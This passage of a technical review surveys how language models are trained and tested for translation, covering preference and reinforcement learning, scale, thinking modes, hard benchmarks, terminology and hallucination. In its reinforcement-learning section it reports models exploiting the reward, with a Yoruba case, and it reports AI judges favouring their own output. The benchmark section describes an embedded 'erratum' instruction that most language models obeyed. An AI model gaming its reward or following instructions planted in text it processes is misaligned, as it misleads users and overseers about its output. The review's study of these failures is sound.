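Here x is the source text, y⁺ the better translation and y⁻ the worse one. p is the probability under the model being trained, and p₀ is the probability under the model before this step. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how much weight departures from the old model get. The quantity shrinks when the better translation gains probability relative to the worse one.

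At Cohere, Kocmi and colleagues took the worse translation from the model they were training. A second model marked its errors and a third corrected them, repeating until no major error remained or they had done ten rounds. If the draft of a station notice had "delayed" where the German meant "cancelled", the draft and the corrected version would differ in little besides that word, so the training would target that mistake.

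In reinforcement learning, the model writes several translations of each text, a scoring program rates them, and training makes the better-rated ones more likely. Han, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Free Post-Training of Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Machine Translation*, trained the Xiaomi models further in this way, with eight translations per text. The reward was the average of the learned metrics xCOMET and CometKiwi, or 0 if the translation was in the wrong language. Training used each reward's difference from the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. In an invented group of four, rewards of 0.84, 0.80, 0.76 and 0 become +0.69, +0.58, +0.46 and −1.73, so training discourages the translation in the wrong language more strongly than it encourages any of the others.

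Reinforcement learning may teach a model to raise its score without translating better. Han and colleagues reduced this risk by averaging the parameters of the models from before and after reinforcement learning. Compared with the fully trained version, the averaged models regained 2.8 to 4.2 BLEU points and lost about half a point on xCOMET with a reference. Reinforcement learning also works on classic translation models. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) applied it to encoder-decoder models with 600 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The larger model gained more in seven of 13 languages. In Yoruba, however, its chrF score rose slightly while its COMET score fell, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that it was exploiting the reward.

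The choice of texts matters at any of these steps. After Cohere's first round of supervised tuning, the model translated more than 90% of the training documents without a major error, so it had little to learn from a random document. Kocmi and colleagues had an early version translate each candidate text into a randomly chosen language and dropped the text if a judge found the result largely free of errors. For TranslateGemma, Google's team used a test that needed less computation. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash translate each text twice, once by always choosing the most likely next piece of text and once with some randomness. They kept the texts where the random version was better by the widest margin, because further attempts were most likely to improve those translations. Zong and colleagues left out the 10,000 sentence pairs with the highest quality scores, reasoning that these were mostly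 short and formulaic.

Cohere is unusual in publishing a score after each step. The scores come from an AI judge and are averaged over 14 languages of the WMT 2025 test.

| Training step | Score afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning on general instructions and new languages | 71.3 | – |
| Supervised tuning on selected translations | 76.2 | +4.9 |
| Preference training | 80.1 | +3.9 |
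| Reinforcement learning with an AI judge's reward | 80.0 | −0.1 |
| Short second round of preference training | 81.8 | +1.8 |

Reinforcement learning made translations more accurate overall but worse in a few languages with little data, which Kocmi and colleagues attribute to the judge's weakness in those languages. The last step corrected this. The figures do not show how much each step contributes on its own, since later steps have fewer errors left to remove. An AI judge also scored much of the training data, so part of the ten-point rise may reflect adaptation to that kind of judge.

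### How much tuning adds as models grow

The largest model that developers have tested with and without translation tuning is Cohere's 218-billion-parameter foundation model, which uses 25 billion of those parameters for any one word piece. Both North Small Translate, which is tuned for translation, and the general model Command A+ are built on it. On the WMT 2026 texts, an AI judge scored North Small Translate at 83.6 and Command A+ at 76.5.

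Command A+ ran with reasoning on and the tuned model without it, so the comparison may understate the effect of tuning. The tuned model had also learned 14 additional languages, all European, which might have inflated its lead. However, its lead was larger in the languages of the Middle East and Asia (86.1 against 77.4) than in those of Europe (82.0 against 76.0), so the new languages cannot explain most of it. The choice of test matters more, since Command A+ scored slightly higher on the metric xCOMET (81.0 against 80.6) when the test used the easier 2024 texts.

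The Xiaomi models and TranslateGemma, which both start from Gemma 3, are the two best sources on the effect of size. The table shows scores on the 2024 texts. For the Xiaomi models, "after" means after continued pretraining and supervised tuning, and the untuned models had eight example translations in the prompt.

| Model family | Size (parameters) | Measure | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
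| Xiaomi | 1 billion | xCOMET | 53.99 | 76.14 | 22.15 |
| Xiaomi | 4 billion | xCOMET | 71.43 | 83.27 | 11.84 |
| Xiaomi | 12 billion | xCOMET | 78.02 | 85.09 | 7.07 |
| TranslateGemma | 4 billion | COMET-22 | 77.2 | 80.1 | 2.9 |
| TranslateGemma | 12 billion | COMET-22 | 81.6 | 83.5 | 1.9 |
| TranslateGemma | 27 billion | COMET-22 | 83.1 | 84.4 | 1.3 |

In both families, the gain shrinks as the model grows. Larger models may have less to learn from tuning, or a metric may have less room to rise when the score is already high. Gains were steadier on metrics that also served as rewards in training. MetricX error scores fell by about a quarter at all three sizes of TranslateGemma, and the reinforcement learning by Han and colleagues added 2.9, 2.6 and 2.8 xCOMET points at 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters. On COMET-22, which was not among TranslateGemma's rewards, its gain shrinks with size. The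 Xiaomi gains also shrink, even though Shang and colleagues used xCOMET to select their training data.

Model size mattered even more when people judged the translations. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* gives COMET-22 scores of 83.5 for the tuned 12-billion-parameter model and 83.1 for the untuned 27-billion one, which alone would suggest that tuning could replace more than half of the parameters. Professional translators also marked both models' errors on texts from the 2025 competition, with the same person scoring every system's version of a document. Averaged over ten language pairs, the penalty was 7.9 for the tuned 12-billion model and 6.4 for the untuned 27-billion one (lower is better). The smaller model did better only in Italian and Marathi.

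At equal size, tuning did help on average, but unevenly.

| Direction | Untuned, 27 billion | Tuned, 27 billion | Tuned, 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Czech–German | 10.2 | 10.3 | 11.4 |
| English–Italian | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| English–Korean | 3.8 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| English–Swahili | 5.2 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| English–Marathi | 4.7 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| English–Serbian | 10.4 | 8.7 | 15.8 |

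Tuning did not help with German, which is common on the web, but it helped considerably with Marathi, Swahili and Serbian. This would be expected if general training data already contains many incidental translations for languages that are common online. However, Italian does not fit the pattern, and ten language pairs are too few to establish it.

The case for scale is therefore strongest for languages such as German, where a 27-billion-parameter model gained nothing from Google's translation-specific training. But a small tuned model can sometimes compete. Lumen tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro in the 2026 human scores, though Lumen's developers had prepared it for that competition.

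### Size and data in specialised models

Tencent's models allow a comparison of size and training within one company. *Hy-MT3* gives results for three sizes in two generations, and all six models translate without a reasoning step first. The largest has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each word piece, so it needs less computing than the middle one. The table shows the main score, given by DeepSeek and Qwen models, for all four of Tencent's tests and for translation between English and the other main languages except Chinese.

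| Size (parameters) | All tests, Hy-MT2 | All tests, Hy-MT3 | Main languages, Hy-MT2 | Main languages, Hy-MT3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion | 56.5 | 75.1 | 82.8 | 88.2 |
| 7 billion | 67.1 | 86.1 | 90.0 | 93.6 |
| 30 billion (3 billion active) | 76.8 | 88.5 | 92.1 | 94.8 |

Across all tests, the new 7-billion-parameter model beat the old 30-billion-parameter one by more than nine points, but most of that lead comes from wider language coverage rather than from better training making up for smaller size. Coverage grew from 38 languages to 102, and one of the four tests consists of 64 languages with less data. The smallest model's score for translation between Chinese and those languages rose from 24.4 in the old generation to 73.5 in the new one. In the main languages, the new generation gained between 2.8 and 5.4 points, and the largest model gained only 0.5 when scored by the OpenAI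 judge. Even these smaller gains have no single cause, because the team also added game texts and prepared the model for faulty text from image recognition.

Size mattered most on difficult Chinese–English texts that require specialist knowledge, where the three Hy-MT3 models scored 76.4, 83.9 and 88.9, from smallest to largest. The largest scored higher than general models of similar size, such as Qwen3.6-35B (84.3), but lower than the much bigger Qwen3.8-Max (92.3), all without thinking. Tencent attributes this to larger models having more capacity to store knowledge. Tuning on translations can teach a model to use the knowledge it has, but a few hundred thousand sentence pairs are a poor way to learn the terminology of every field.

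#### Classic models against tuned language models

Zong and colleagues, from Dalian University of Technology (DLUT) and the company GTCOM, built both kinds of system for the 2025 competition. Their classic models had 24 encoder and 24 decoder layers and trained on between 10.6 million and 120 million sentence pairs, depending on the languages. For some versions, the team added artificial pairs by translating ordinary target-language text into the source language. They compared the classic models with Gemma 3, untuned and after tuning on 100,000 pairs. The table gives BLEU and xCOMET scores for the classic version with the higher xCOMET score and for Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters.

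| Direction | Classic model | Untuned Gemma 3 | Tuned Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech–German | 29.7 / 93.7 | 25.5 / 94.2 | 26.7 / 94.5 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 28.3 / 88.7 | 30.5 / 91.5 | 30.5 / 92.1 |
| English–Ukrainian | 26.2 / 67.6 | 27.2 / 80.3 | 29.6 / 81.6 |
| English–Russian | 28.9 / 91.6 | 28.0 / 91.7 | 29.5 / 91.5 |
| English–Serbian | 38.4 / 90.5 | 26.6 / 90.3 | 31.9 / 91.0 |

Gemma scored well above the classic models on xCOMET when translating into Ukrainian and about the same in the other three directions. The classic models scored higher on BLEU for Czech–German and much higher for Serbian. Part of their BLEU advantage may come from wording that tends to resemble their training translations. Serbian also has two alphabets, and a translation in the wrong one shares almost no words with the reference, which could be why the untuned 12-billion-parameter Gemma scored 11.4 on BLEU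 but 86.3 on xCOMET in Serbian. Tuning on 100,000 pairs raised the 27-billion-parameter model's xCOMET score by at most 1.3 points and lowered it by 0.2 in Russian, so most of Gemma's strength in this comparison came from its general training.

The experiment cannot separate the effect of the network's design from the effects of its size and training data. Gemma had far more parameters and was trained on all kinds of text. That text may have included the test sentences, since the Czech–German ones date from 2019.

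Classic models do better when developers start from a large multilingual one. *EnSiTa* (2026) compares systems on government texts in English, Sinhala and Tamil, after tuning each on the same 25,000 examples. Averaged over the six directions, a version of NLLB with 600 million parameters scored 56.0 on a character-overlap measure. Gemma models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters scored 46.5 and 54.6, and only the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model scored higher than NLLB, at 57.1. A classic model with no earlier training on other languages scored 40.0.

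In the same test, a model already trained for translation started ahead of its general counterpart but fell behind after extra tuning. Before the tuning, TranslateGemma with 12 billion parameters scored 43.2, while plain Gemma of the same size scored near zero, probably because it surrounded its translations with conversational text. Afterwards plain Gemma led by 57.1 to 53.6. The tuning also lowered the smaller TranslateGemma's score for English into Tamil, from 39.1 to 29.8. A company that wants to adapt a model to its own texts might therefore do better to start from the general version, at least in languages like these.

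### More computing for each answer

A developer can also improve translations without changing the model by letting it use more computation on each text, usually through a thinking mode. Tencent ran several general models with thinking off and on, which held size and training constant.

| General model | Main judges, off | Main judges, on | OpenAI judge, off | OpenAI judge, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
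| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 84.27 | 94.09 | 78.98 | 82.68 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 75.87 | 84.81 | 75.66 | 77.79 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 68.47 | 78.81 | 70.04 | 73.43 |
| Gemma 4 E4B (a small model) | 59.95 | 61.61 | 61.63 | 63.06 |

All four gained with both sets of judges, but the sizes of the gains are doubtful. DeepSeek's gain of almost ten points is the least reliable, because the model was also a judge. Gemma 4 31B was not a judge, yet its gain was four times as large with the main judges as with the OpenAI judge. Most of Gemma's gain came from the test between Mandarin and five other languages used in China, where its score rose from 50.7 to 73.1 with the main judges but stayed at about 55 with the OpenAI judge. Between English and the main languages other than Chinese, where the judges are likely to be more reliable, thinking raised Gemma's score only from 93.2 to 94.9.

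Comparisons between tuned and general models therefore depend on whether thinking is on. On the WMT 2026 texts, Tencent's largest tuned model scored 85.6 without thinking, while Gemma 4 31B scored 80.0 without thinking and 84.1 with it. Thinking closed most of the gap created by Tencent's tuning, data and language coverage.

In a different use of extra computing, Cohere had its tuned model translate a text, mark the errors in its draft and then correct them. This raised the score on the WMT 2026 texts from 83.6 to 84.4, but lowered the share of glossary terms in place from 89.7% to 87.9%. The gain may have been small because tuning had already removed most of the errors that a review would catch, or because the model missed the same errors again.

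#### Choosing among several drafts

Another way to use more computing power is to produce many translations and pick one. In Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), *On Temperature-Constrained Non-Deterministic Machine Translation*, 22 systems, both classic models and language models, each translated every text ten times, with some randomness in the choice of words. By automatic metrics, the best of the ten was better than the single translation the same system gives when it always takes the most likely next piece of text. Wang and colleagues treat this as a theoretical ceiling, because a user has no reference translation with which to find the best draft. When they compared five strong systems, the ranking depended largely on the worst translation each had produced.

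For UvA-MT, the University of Amsterdam's 2026 entry, Wu and colleagues used only general models and this kind of extra work, with no translation training of their own. They had earlier found that translations improve more when the model writes drafts in sequence, each time asked to improve on the last, than when it writes them independently. They tested this with GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, on the 2024 texts in six languages, and used CometKiwi to choose among the drafts. They also measured the result with metrics of the same kind, so the improvement may be smaller to a human reader.

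For the competition, Wu and colleagues replaced CometKiwi with an AI judge that compares two drafts at a time. The judge's preference could depend on which draft came first. On English–Chinese texts, swapping the order changed the result in 13.5% of cases with Gemini 3.5 Flash and in about half with the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers therefore ran each comparison twice, once in each order.

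The entry still finished about two points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. No one has published human scores for Gemini 3.5 Flash or GPT-5.4 working alone on the same texts, so the gain from the drafts and the voting is unknown. Even the better judges usually missed the top-rated draft, so most of the benefit of writing more drafts depends on judges that can tell good translations apart.

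## Tests built from hard examples

Raters have trouble telling good translations apart partly because most test texts produce few errors. Suppose system A makes a serious error in 4% of ordinary segments and system B in 8%, and each error lowers a segment's score by 40 points. Their average scores differ by only 1.6 points, which is less than the standard error of about 2.2 points that rater disagreement produces in a test of 100 segments. If harder texts raise the error rates to 40% and 80%, the difference is 16 points.

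Test organisers usually draw texts from a chosen domain, such as online news. According to *TACTICS* (2026), a test set built this way may lack the language features on which systems differ, because nobody selects for them. Even at WMT 2026, where the organisers looked for difficult texts, one strong system made no major error in about three quarters of the segments.

To build a harder test, researchers can collect texts on which systems have already failed, or choose material that demands special knowledge, such as contracts or novels. Collecting failures can turn up problems that nobody predicted, but the scores depend on which systems' failures the researchers collected.

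### The Last Translation Benchmark

Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) collected translation failures in their Last Translation Benchmark. The first version, from September 2026, has 3,456 examples in 109 languages, written by contributors from 207 institutions. About 95% are text, with an average length of 20 words, and the rest use images, audio or video. Almost three quarters of all the examples are for translation into English.

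A contributor writes a difficult text and a correct translation of it. The website shows translations of the text by up to ten systems, and the contributor uses the systems' mistakes to write one or more rules that any good translation must satisfy. Gemini 3.1 Pro checks every translation against every rule. The contributor can submit the example only if the human translation passes and no more than two of the automatic ones do. Another contributor who knows both languages then checks that the errors matter and that an expert translator could translate the text correctly from the same input.

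One example is translating the English sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record" into Czech. The nurses must be men, because they hold a men's record. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used forms of *sestra*, a Czech word for a nurse that also means "sister" and implies a woman. A translation of this example fails if it uses *sestra* or a similar word, so all three failed. The human translator passed with *zdravotníci*, a masculine word for medical workers. It is a little broader than "nurses", but the rule does not cover that loss of precision.

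A language model asked only to rate the Czech sentences might miss the mistake for the same reason that the translating models made it. Given the rule, it only has to look for one kind of word. Zouhar and colleagues call a model in this role a verifier. A system's score is the percentage of examples in which its translation passes every rule.

The table shows results for 911 text examples selected for difficulty and variety, with Gemma 4 as the verifier. The last two columns come from a smaller check in which human raters scored each translation before and after seeing the rules.

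| System | Kind | Shown to contributors | Passed all rules (%) | CometKiwi | People, before rules | People, after rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | – | – | 99.1 | 60.4 | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | general | yes | 43.7 | 64.6 | 77.0 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | general | yes | 34.5 | 65.3 | – | – |
| Gemma 4 | general | yes | 12.0 | 66.4 | 57.7 | 45.3 |
| TranslateGemma | tuned | no | 8.6 | 68.8 | – | – |
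| HY-MT2 | tuned | no | 4.3 | 68.7 | – | – |
| Google Translate | commercial service | yes | 2.9 | 69.8 | 39.4 | 27.7 |
| Lara | commercial service | no | 2.3 | 71.0 | – | – |
| NLLB | classic | no | 2.1 | 65.5 | – | – |

TranslateGemma, the best specialised system, ranked 12th out of 29. Translation-specific training seems to help little with examples like these. Cohere's general model Command A passed 1.9% of them, and the version tuned for translation passed 3.1%.

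Most failures happened because the models did not identify the difficulty. When Zouhar and colleagues put the rules into the prompt, the language models' average pass rate rose from 7.3% to 89.8%. When the models wrote their own rules first, it rose only to 13.0%. A user who already knows what could go wrong can therefore get a much better translation from a chatbot by adding a note such as "the nurses are men". Users cannot do this with a service that accepts only the text to be translated.

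Following instructions can also be a weakness. One English text to be translated into French begins with a bracketed "erratum" that gives the target language as Japanese. Most of the language models translated the text into Japanese, while Google Translate translated all of it, including the erratum, into French.

#### How reliable the rules are

The same person writes the rules and the human translation, so the human translation's pass rate of 99.1% is weak evidence of its quality. To check that quality, Zouhar and colleagues had 22 annotators score translations of 317 examples in 19 language pairs, using contrastive ESA. The human translations ranked first, leading Gemini 3.1 Pro by only 4.4 points before the annotators saw the rules and by 22.7 points afterwards. The annotators may have overlooked errors at first, or the rules may have persuaded them to treat a small flaw as a serious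 one. Zouhar and colleagues suggest that annotators and rule writers may differ on how much a given problem matters. If so, some Gemini translations that fail a rule would satisfy many readers.

The choice of verifier affects the ranking of systems much less than the choice of an ordinary AI judge does. Zouhar and colleagues measured how similarly different models ranked the systems, on a scale where 100 means the same order. The models averaged 86.9 as verifiers and 72.1 as ordinary judges. The verifiers' rankings also agreed far better with the human ranking, scoring 90.5 compared with 34.9 for the ordinary judges.

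Verifiers also showed less self-preference, measured as the gap between the rank a model gives its own translations and the average rank other models give them, as a percentage of the number of models. Gemma 4 favoured itself by 27.7% as an ordinary judge and 9.0% as a verifier, and GPT-5.4 Mini by 14.7% and 8.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked itself lower than the other models did in both roles, by 8.3% as a judge and 8.9% as a verifier.

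CometKiwi scored Google Translate at 69.8 and the human translation at 60.4, the lowest score in the comparison. It ranks the systems in the table in almost the reverse order of their pass rates. The metric compares a translation directly with the source, so it may penalise a translator who replaces an idiom with a different expression of the same meaning. CometKiwi scores are therefore misleading for text full of idioms and wordplay.

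#### How the selection affects the scores

Because no more than two automatic translations may pass, the ten systems shown to contributors cannot average much more than 20%. In the table of results they average 15%. Gemini's 43.7% therefore does not mean that it mistranslates more than half of what people give it. If all ten systems had been as good as Gemini, their scores would have been far lower than 43.7%, because contributors would have had to find sentences that at least eight of them mistranslated. Zouhar and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test and warn against using it to estimate the quality that a typical user gets.

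Selection most affects the systems that contributors were shown. Nine of the ten were general models and the tenth was Google Translate, so contributors were mainly looking for sentences that general models get wrong. TranslateGemma, HY-MT2 and Lara did not have this disadvantage, yet they finished far behind Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol, so selection cannot explain their results. Google Translate's 2.9% is harder to interpret because its own mistakes helped decide which examples were included.

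The choice of material favours large general models. Common difficulties include metaphors, cultural references and words with several meanings, and about 10% of the full set includes instructions, such as a 20-character limit, which NLLB cannot process. The language models all received the same general prompt instead of their developers' own prompts, which may have hurt TranslateGemma. Cohere, Google and OpenAI helped pay for the platform, although Cohere's models did poorly.

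### Specialist texts and novels

For a test of specialist knowledge, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *HardMTBench*, chose 10,000 pairs of Chinese and English texts from 12 fields, including finance, law, healthcare and history. They work at Tencent, whose HY-MT2 models are among the 22 systems they tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated about 84,600 candidate pairs from 0 to 100 for the knowledge they require (D) and for difficulty (F), and listed their technical terms. The hardness score is

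H = 0.4D + 0.4F + 0.2T

T measures the density of terms. It is 50 times the number of terms, divided by the length of the Chinese text in hundreds of characters, and is capped at 100. Suppose a 200-character clause from an insurance contract has two terms, so T is 50. If D = 80 and F = 70, its hardness is 32 + 28 + 10 = 70. Li and colleagues took the hardest texts in each field. They did not choose texts based on any system's failures, so the test avoids the main selection problem of the Last Translation Benchmark.

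The table compares the results with those on FLORES for Chinese into English. The judge was GPT-OSS 120B.

| System | Kind | FLORES, AI judge | HardMTBench, AI judge | HardMTBench, xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | general | 94.9 | 91.4 | 65.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | general | 95.1 | 90.9 | 64.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | general | 94.8 | 90.2 | 64.5 |
| Qwen-MT-Plus | commercial service | 94.4 | 89.3 | 65.4 |
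| HY-MT2, 30 billion parameters | tuned | 93.5 | 88.6 | 69.4 |
| HY-MT2, 7 billion parameters | tuned | 91.2 | 84.2 | 67.5 |
| Microsoft Translator | commercial service | 89.4 | 77.8 | 54.4 |

The gap between the best and worst of the 22 systems roughly doubled, from 7.9 points on FLORES to 15.7 on the harder texts, mostly because the weak systems' scores fell more. Microsoft Translator went from 5.5 points behind GPT-5.5 to 13.6 behind. The three general models at the top were within 0.3 points of each other on FLORES and within 1.2 on the harder texts. A hard test like this is good at exposing weak systems but not much better than an easy one at ranking the leaders.

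Whether tuned models are ahead of general ones depends on the measure. The AI judge rated the general models higher, while xCOMET rated Tencent's tuned models higher. Li and colleagues also counted how often the expected technical term appeared in the translation, averaged over both directions. Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 64.5%, while the larger HY-MT2 model got 53.6% and the 7-billion-parameter one 43.6%. This supports the AI judge's ranking, but the count gives no credit for correct synonyms, and Gemini had picked out the terms. History, with its official titles, old names and historical language, was the hardest field on every measure.

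Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, chose sentences containing culture-specific expressions from novels such as *Don Quixote* and *The Great Gatsby*. One Chinese saying, for example, translates literally as "speak of Cao Cao and Cao Cao arrives", after a famous warlord, but its English equivalent is "speak of the devil". The test covers 12 directions between English, Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Spanish, with up to 200 sentences in each. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, rated every translation from 1 to 7 on five qualities, including accuracy, naturalness and adaptation to the reader's culture.

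General models again did best. Grok-4.1 averaged 5.18 and DeepSeek-V3.2 5.08, compared with 4.50 for Google Translate, 3.98 for the Chinese service Youdao and 3.10 for NLLB. Within the general Qwen2.5 family, scores rose from 4.10 at 7 billion parameters to 4.91 at 72 billion. But Seed-X, a translation-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, scored 4.76, slightly above the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Thinking mode added between 0.09 and 0.18 points for the five models tested with and without it.

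Yuan and colleagues also gave several models multiple-choice questions about the right rendering of each expression. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5's translations averaged 5.11 for accuracy when it answered correctly and 4.52 when it did not. Some translations were still poor even though the model had chosen the right rendering. The Last Translation Benchmark points to the same problem, that models often fail to apply knowledge they have until something draws their attention to it.

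These scores are reported to two decimals but are less precise than that. Two professional annotators scoring the same translations agreed only moderately, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.49, and the small judge's scores matched theirs about as closely. The novels and their published translations may have been in the models' training data, which would especially help large general models. All the models are also some generations old.

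### Terminology tasks and test suites

Companies often need a translation to use a prescribed term even when other terms would be correct, and WMT has a separate competition for this. Semenov, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Terminology Translation Task*, describe two tests. One used software documentation translated from English into German, Spanish and Russian, with 500 sentences per language and a glossary of one or two entries per sentence. The other used chapters of up to 2,000 words from the annual reports of the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, with glossaries of up to 1,000 entries.

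Each system translated the texts without a glossary, with the proper one, and with a list of random words with their translations from the reference. The random list is needed because any glossary reveals part of the reference translation, which raises an overlap score whether or not the words are technical terms. The table shows results for the software sentences. Quality is the score on a variant of chrF that also counts shared words.

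| System | Method | Terms correct, proper glossary (%) | Quality, no glossary | Quality, random words | Quality, proper glossary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-term-guide | prompts a general model, apparently OpenAI's o3 | 99.1 | 63.6 | 68.1 | 71.0 |
| DuTerm | tuned NLLB draft, corrected by GPT-4o | 98.2 | 61.6 | 66.4 | 70.1 |
| Laniqo | tuned 9-billion-parameter model, 100 drafts per sentence | 99.3 | 55.0 | 60.2 | 61.7 |
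| GPT-4.1 nano | small general model with a long prompt | 90.7 | – | – | 67.4 |
| CommandA-WMT | Cohere's tuned model | 79.9 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 65.9 |
| CurTermNLLB | small tuned NLLB | 63.4 | 55.6 | 58.8 | 60.1 |

A general model with good instructions matched the best specialised entry on terminology and beat it by nine points on quality. Giving the general model the proper glossary raised its quality by 7.4 points, but giving it random words instead raised quality by 4.5, so knowing the terms explains less than half of the gain.

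The long financial documents were harder, and GPT-4.1 nano's accuracy fell to 54.7%. The two entries that stood out were Erlendur, a set of prompts and processing steps around the general model GPT-4.1, and Cohere's tuned model. Cohere's model got 83.6% of terms right, against 78.7% for Erlendur, but Erlendur was ahead on quality by 0.6 points and had fewer errors according to two AI judges. The general and specialised approaches therefore performed about equally, though the contest had only four entries and a baseline, and no human raters.

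These results also help to explain why DeepL scored only 47.8% for glossary terms in Cohere's comparison, since Kocmi and colleagues used the same texts. The system o3-term-guide scored about the same, 49.2%, on the software sentences with the list of random words, so DeepL may hardly have used the glossary as Cohere supplied it. Semenov and colleagues also accepted terms with different grammatical endings, which Cohere apparently did not.

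For the 2026 task, WMT replaced the easy sentence test with one in which systems must infer the terms from sample translations. The languages now include Polish and Basque, which have many word endings. WMT also now measures whether each term is grammatical in its sentence. Previously, a system could score well by pasting in the dictionary form.

*Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (Gebeşçe et al., 2026) reports that large general models without extra training were best at finding technical terms in English scientific texts, while smaller tuned models were better at correcting terms in complete Turkish translations. According to GGLab's *Sigturk Shared Task Eacl26* (2026), a tuned model with 4 billion parameters beat GPT-5.2 at correction. Human experts were still much better at using the prescribed terms.

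Researchers who want to test some other difficulty can add a test suite to the main WMT competition. They write texts that all contain one kind of problem, such as ambiguous pronouns, and choose how to score the results. The organisers mix these texts with the ordinary ones, have every participating system translate them, and return the translations to the researchers. WMT (2026) justifies the scheme on the grounds that serious flaws may otherwise be "hidden in the average". From 2026, researchers can include their own instructions for each text and use language models to write or score the examples. A suite that measures one problem well is more useful than an overall score, but only to people whose texts contain that problem.

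### Invented and missing content

Translators call content that has no basis in the source an addition, and AI researchers call it a hallucination. It is a serious error because a reader who does not know the source language cannot detect it.

Machine translation systems hallucinated before chatbots existed. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) found hallucination rates well above 10% in some translation directions for classic multilingual models, mostly in low-resource languages and when translating out of English. General-purpose models fail differently, mostly by answering in the wrong language, writing too much or not translating at all, according to earlier research that *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) cites.

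*Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Alibaba and Tianjin University, presents a test built from general models' translation failures. Four general models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, translated about 4 million English sentences into 11 widely used languages. Three AI judges marked suspicious translations, and five linguists checked those that at least two judges had marked. This left 5,435 confirmed failures of four types: text left untranslated, text in the wrong language, invented additions and endless repetition. For example, one Chinese translation of a sentence about buying a television box added Tmall, a Chinese shopping site, as the place to buy it.

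About one in 3,000 of the 16 million translations was a confirmed case, though the judges may have missed others. Additions made up 68.8% of failures by Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, while output in the wrong language made up 69.2% of failures by GPT-4o mini.

Wu and colleagues then had 17 models translate the sentences behind these cases. GPT-4o mini failed on 33.2%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 33.5% and GPT-4o on 33.6%. The tuned model Seed-X did worst, failing on 84.0%. The test setup may have contributed to this large gap. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were also two of the three judges, and all the models got the same simple prompt, which may differ from the wording Seed-X was trained on. The rates cover only sentences that had already caused a failure, so they do not measure how often the models invent content in ordinary use.

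Translation-specific training can also reduce hallucinations. In *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025), preference training aimed at invented content cut hallucinations by 96% on average without lowering general quality, and by 89% in three languages that were not in the training data. Natural cases are so rare that the researchers had to translate huge amounts of text to find enough examples. For *HAT*, professional translators marked 350,959 samples in 38 language pairs, which developers can use to build and test detectors.

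Omissions are harder to spot than additions, because a translation with a missing sentence can still read smoothly. Wu and colleagues had no category for omissions. In the WMT financial documents, the AI judges did list them, but they listed mistranslations and wrong terms more often. The clearest comparison between the two kinds of system is still the 2022 test in which PaLM left out more than the best specialised system, but both systems are now outdated. A rule like those in the Last Translation Benchmark could test for omissions directly, for example by requiring a translated station notice to mention both the cancelled train and the replacement bus.

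## Languages with little written data

Translation systems invent content most often in low-resource languages, which have little digital text to train on. Study results also conflict most for these languages. In one 2026 test, Google Translate outperformed the chatbots in most of them, while in another the leading chatbots scored about 15 points higher than Microsoft Translator.

### What scarce data does to each kind of system

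General models learn from translations that happen to appear in their training text. Smaller languages have fewer of these, and even their ordinary text can be poor. According to *Nsanku* (2026), a test of language models on Ghanaian languages, earlier researchers found that a public vocabulary built from Wikipedia for Twi, a major language of Ghana, had only 935 words, and that words from other languages dominated the one for Yoruba.

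NLLB's developers instead collected translations for about 200 languages. They searched the web for sentences that matched in meaning across languages and paid translators to produce more for some of the smallest languages. One network handles all the languages, so a language with little parallel text can benefit from what the network learns from related languages.

The drawback of NLLB, a specialised translation system, is that it supports only a fixed list of languages. Nheengatu, an Amazonian language with 6,000 to 10,000 speakers, is not on the list. In *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu*, Carraro, Zevallos and colleagues (2026) had to add a language code for it before they could train NLLB, and they initialised that code from the one for Guarani, a related language. Users can ask a general-purpose model for any language by name, but it may answer in a different one.

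Both kinds of system usually translate out of a small language better than into it. *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025) explains that a model translating into English already writes good English, so it mostly needs the meanings of the source words. When it translates into the small language, it must also get that language's grammar and word endings right.

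In 2023, Robinson and colleagues tested ChatGPT on 204 languages. As *Nsanku* summarises their results, ChatGPT did worse than traditional systems in 84.1% of them. It beat NLLB in 47% of the languages with plenty of data, but in only 6% of those with little.

General models have improved a great deal since then. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) compared nine of them with NLLB for translating question-and-answer pairs into many languages. GPT-5.4 judged the translations in pairs, without being told which system had produced each one. On average across 40 languages, it chose GPT-5.2's translation over NLLB's 94.8% of the time, and the older GPT-4o's over NLLB's 87.1% of the time. OpenAI made the judge and both of these models, so self-preference may account for part of the margin.

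### Pandemic texts in 36 languages

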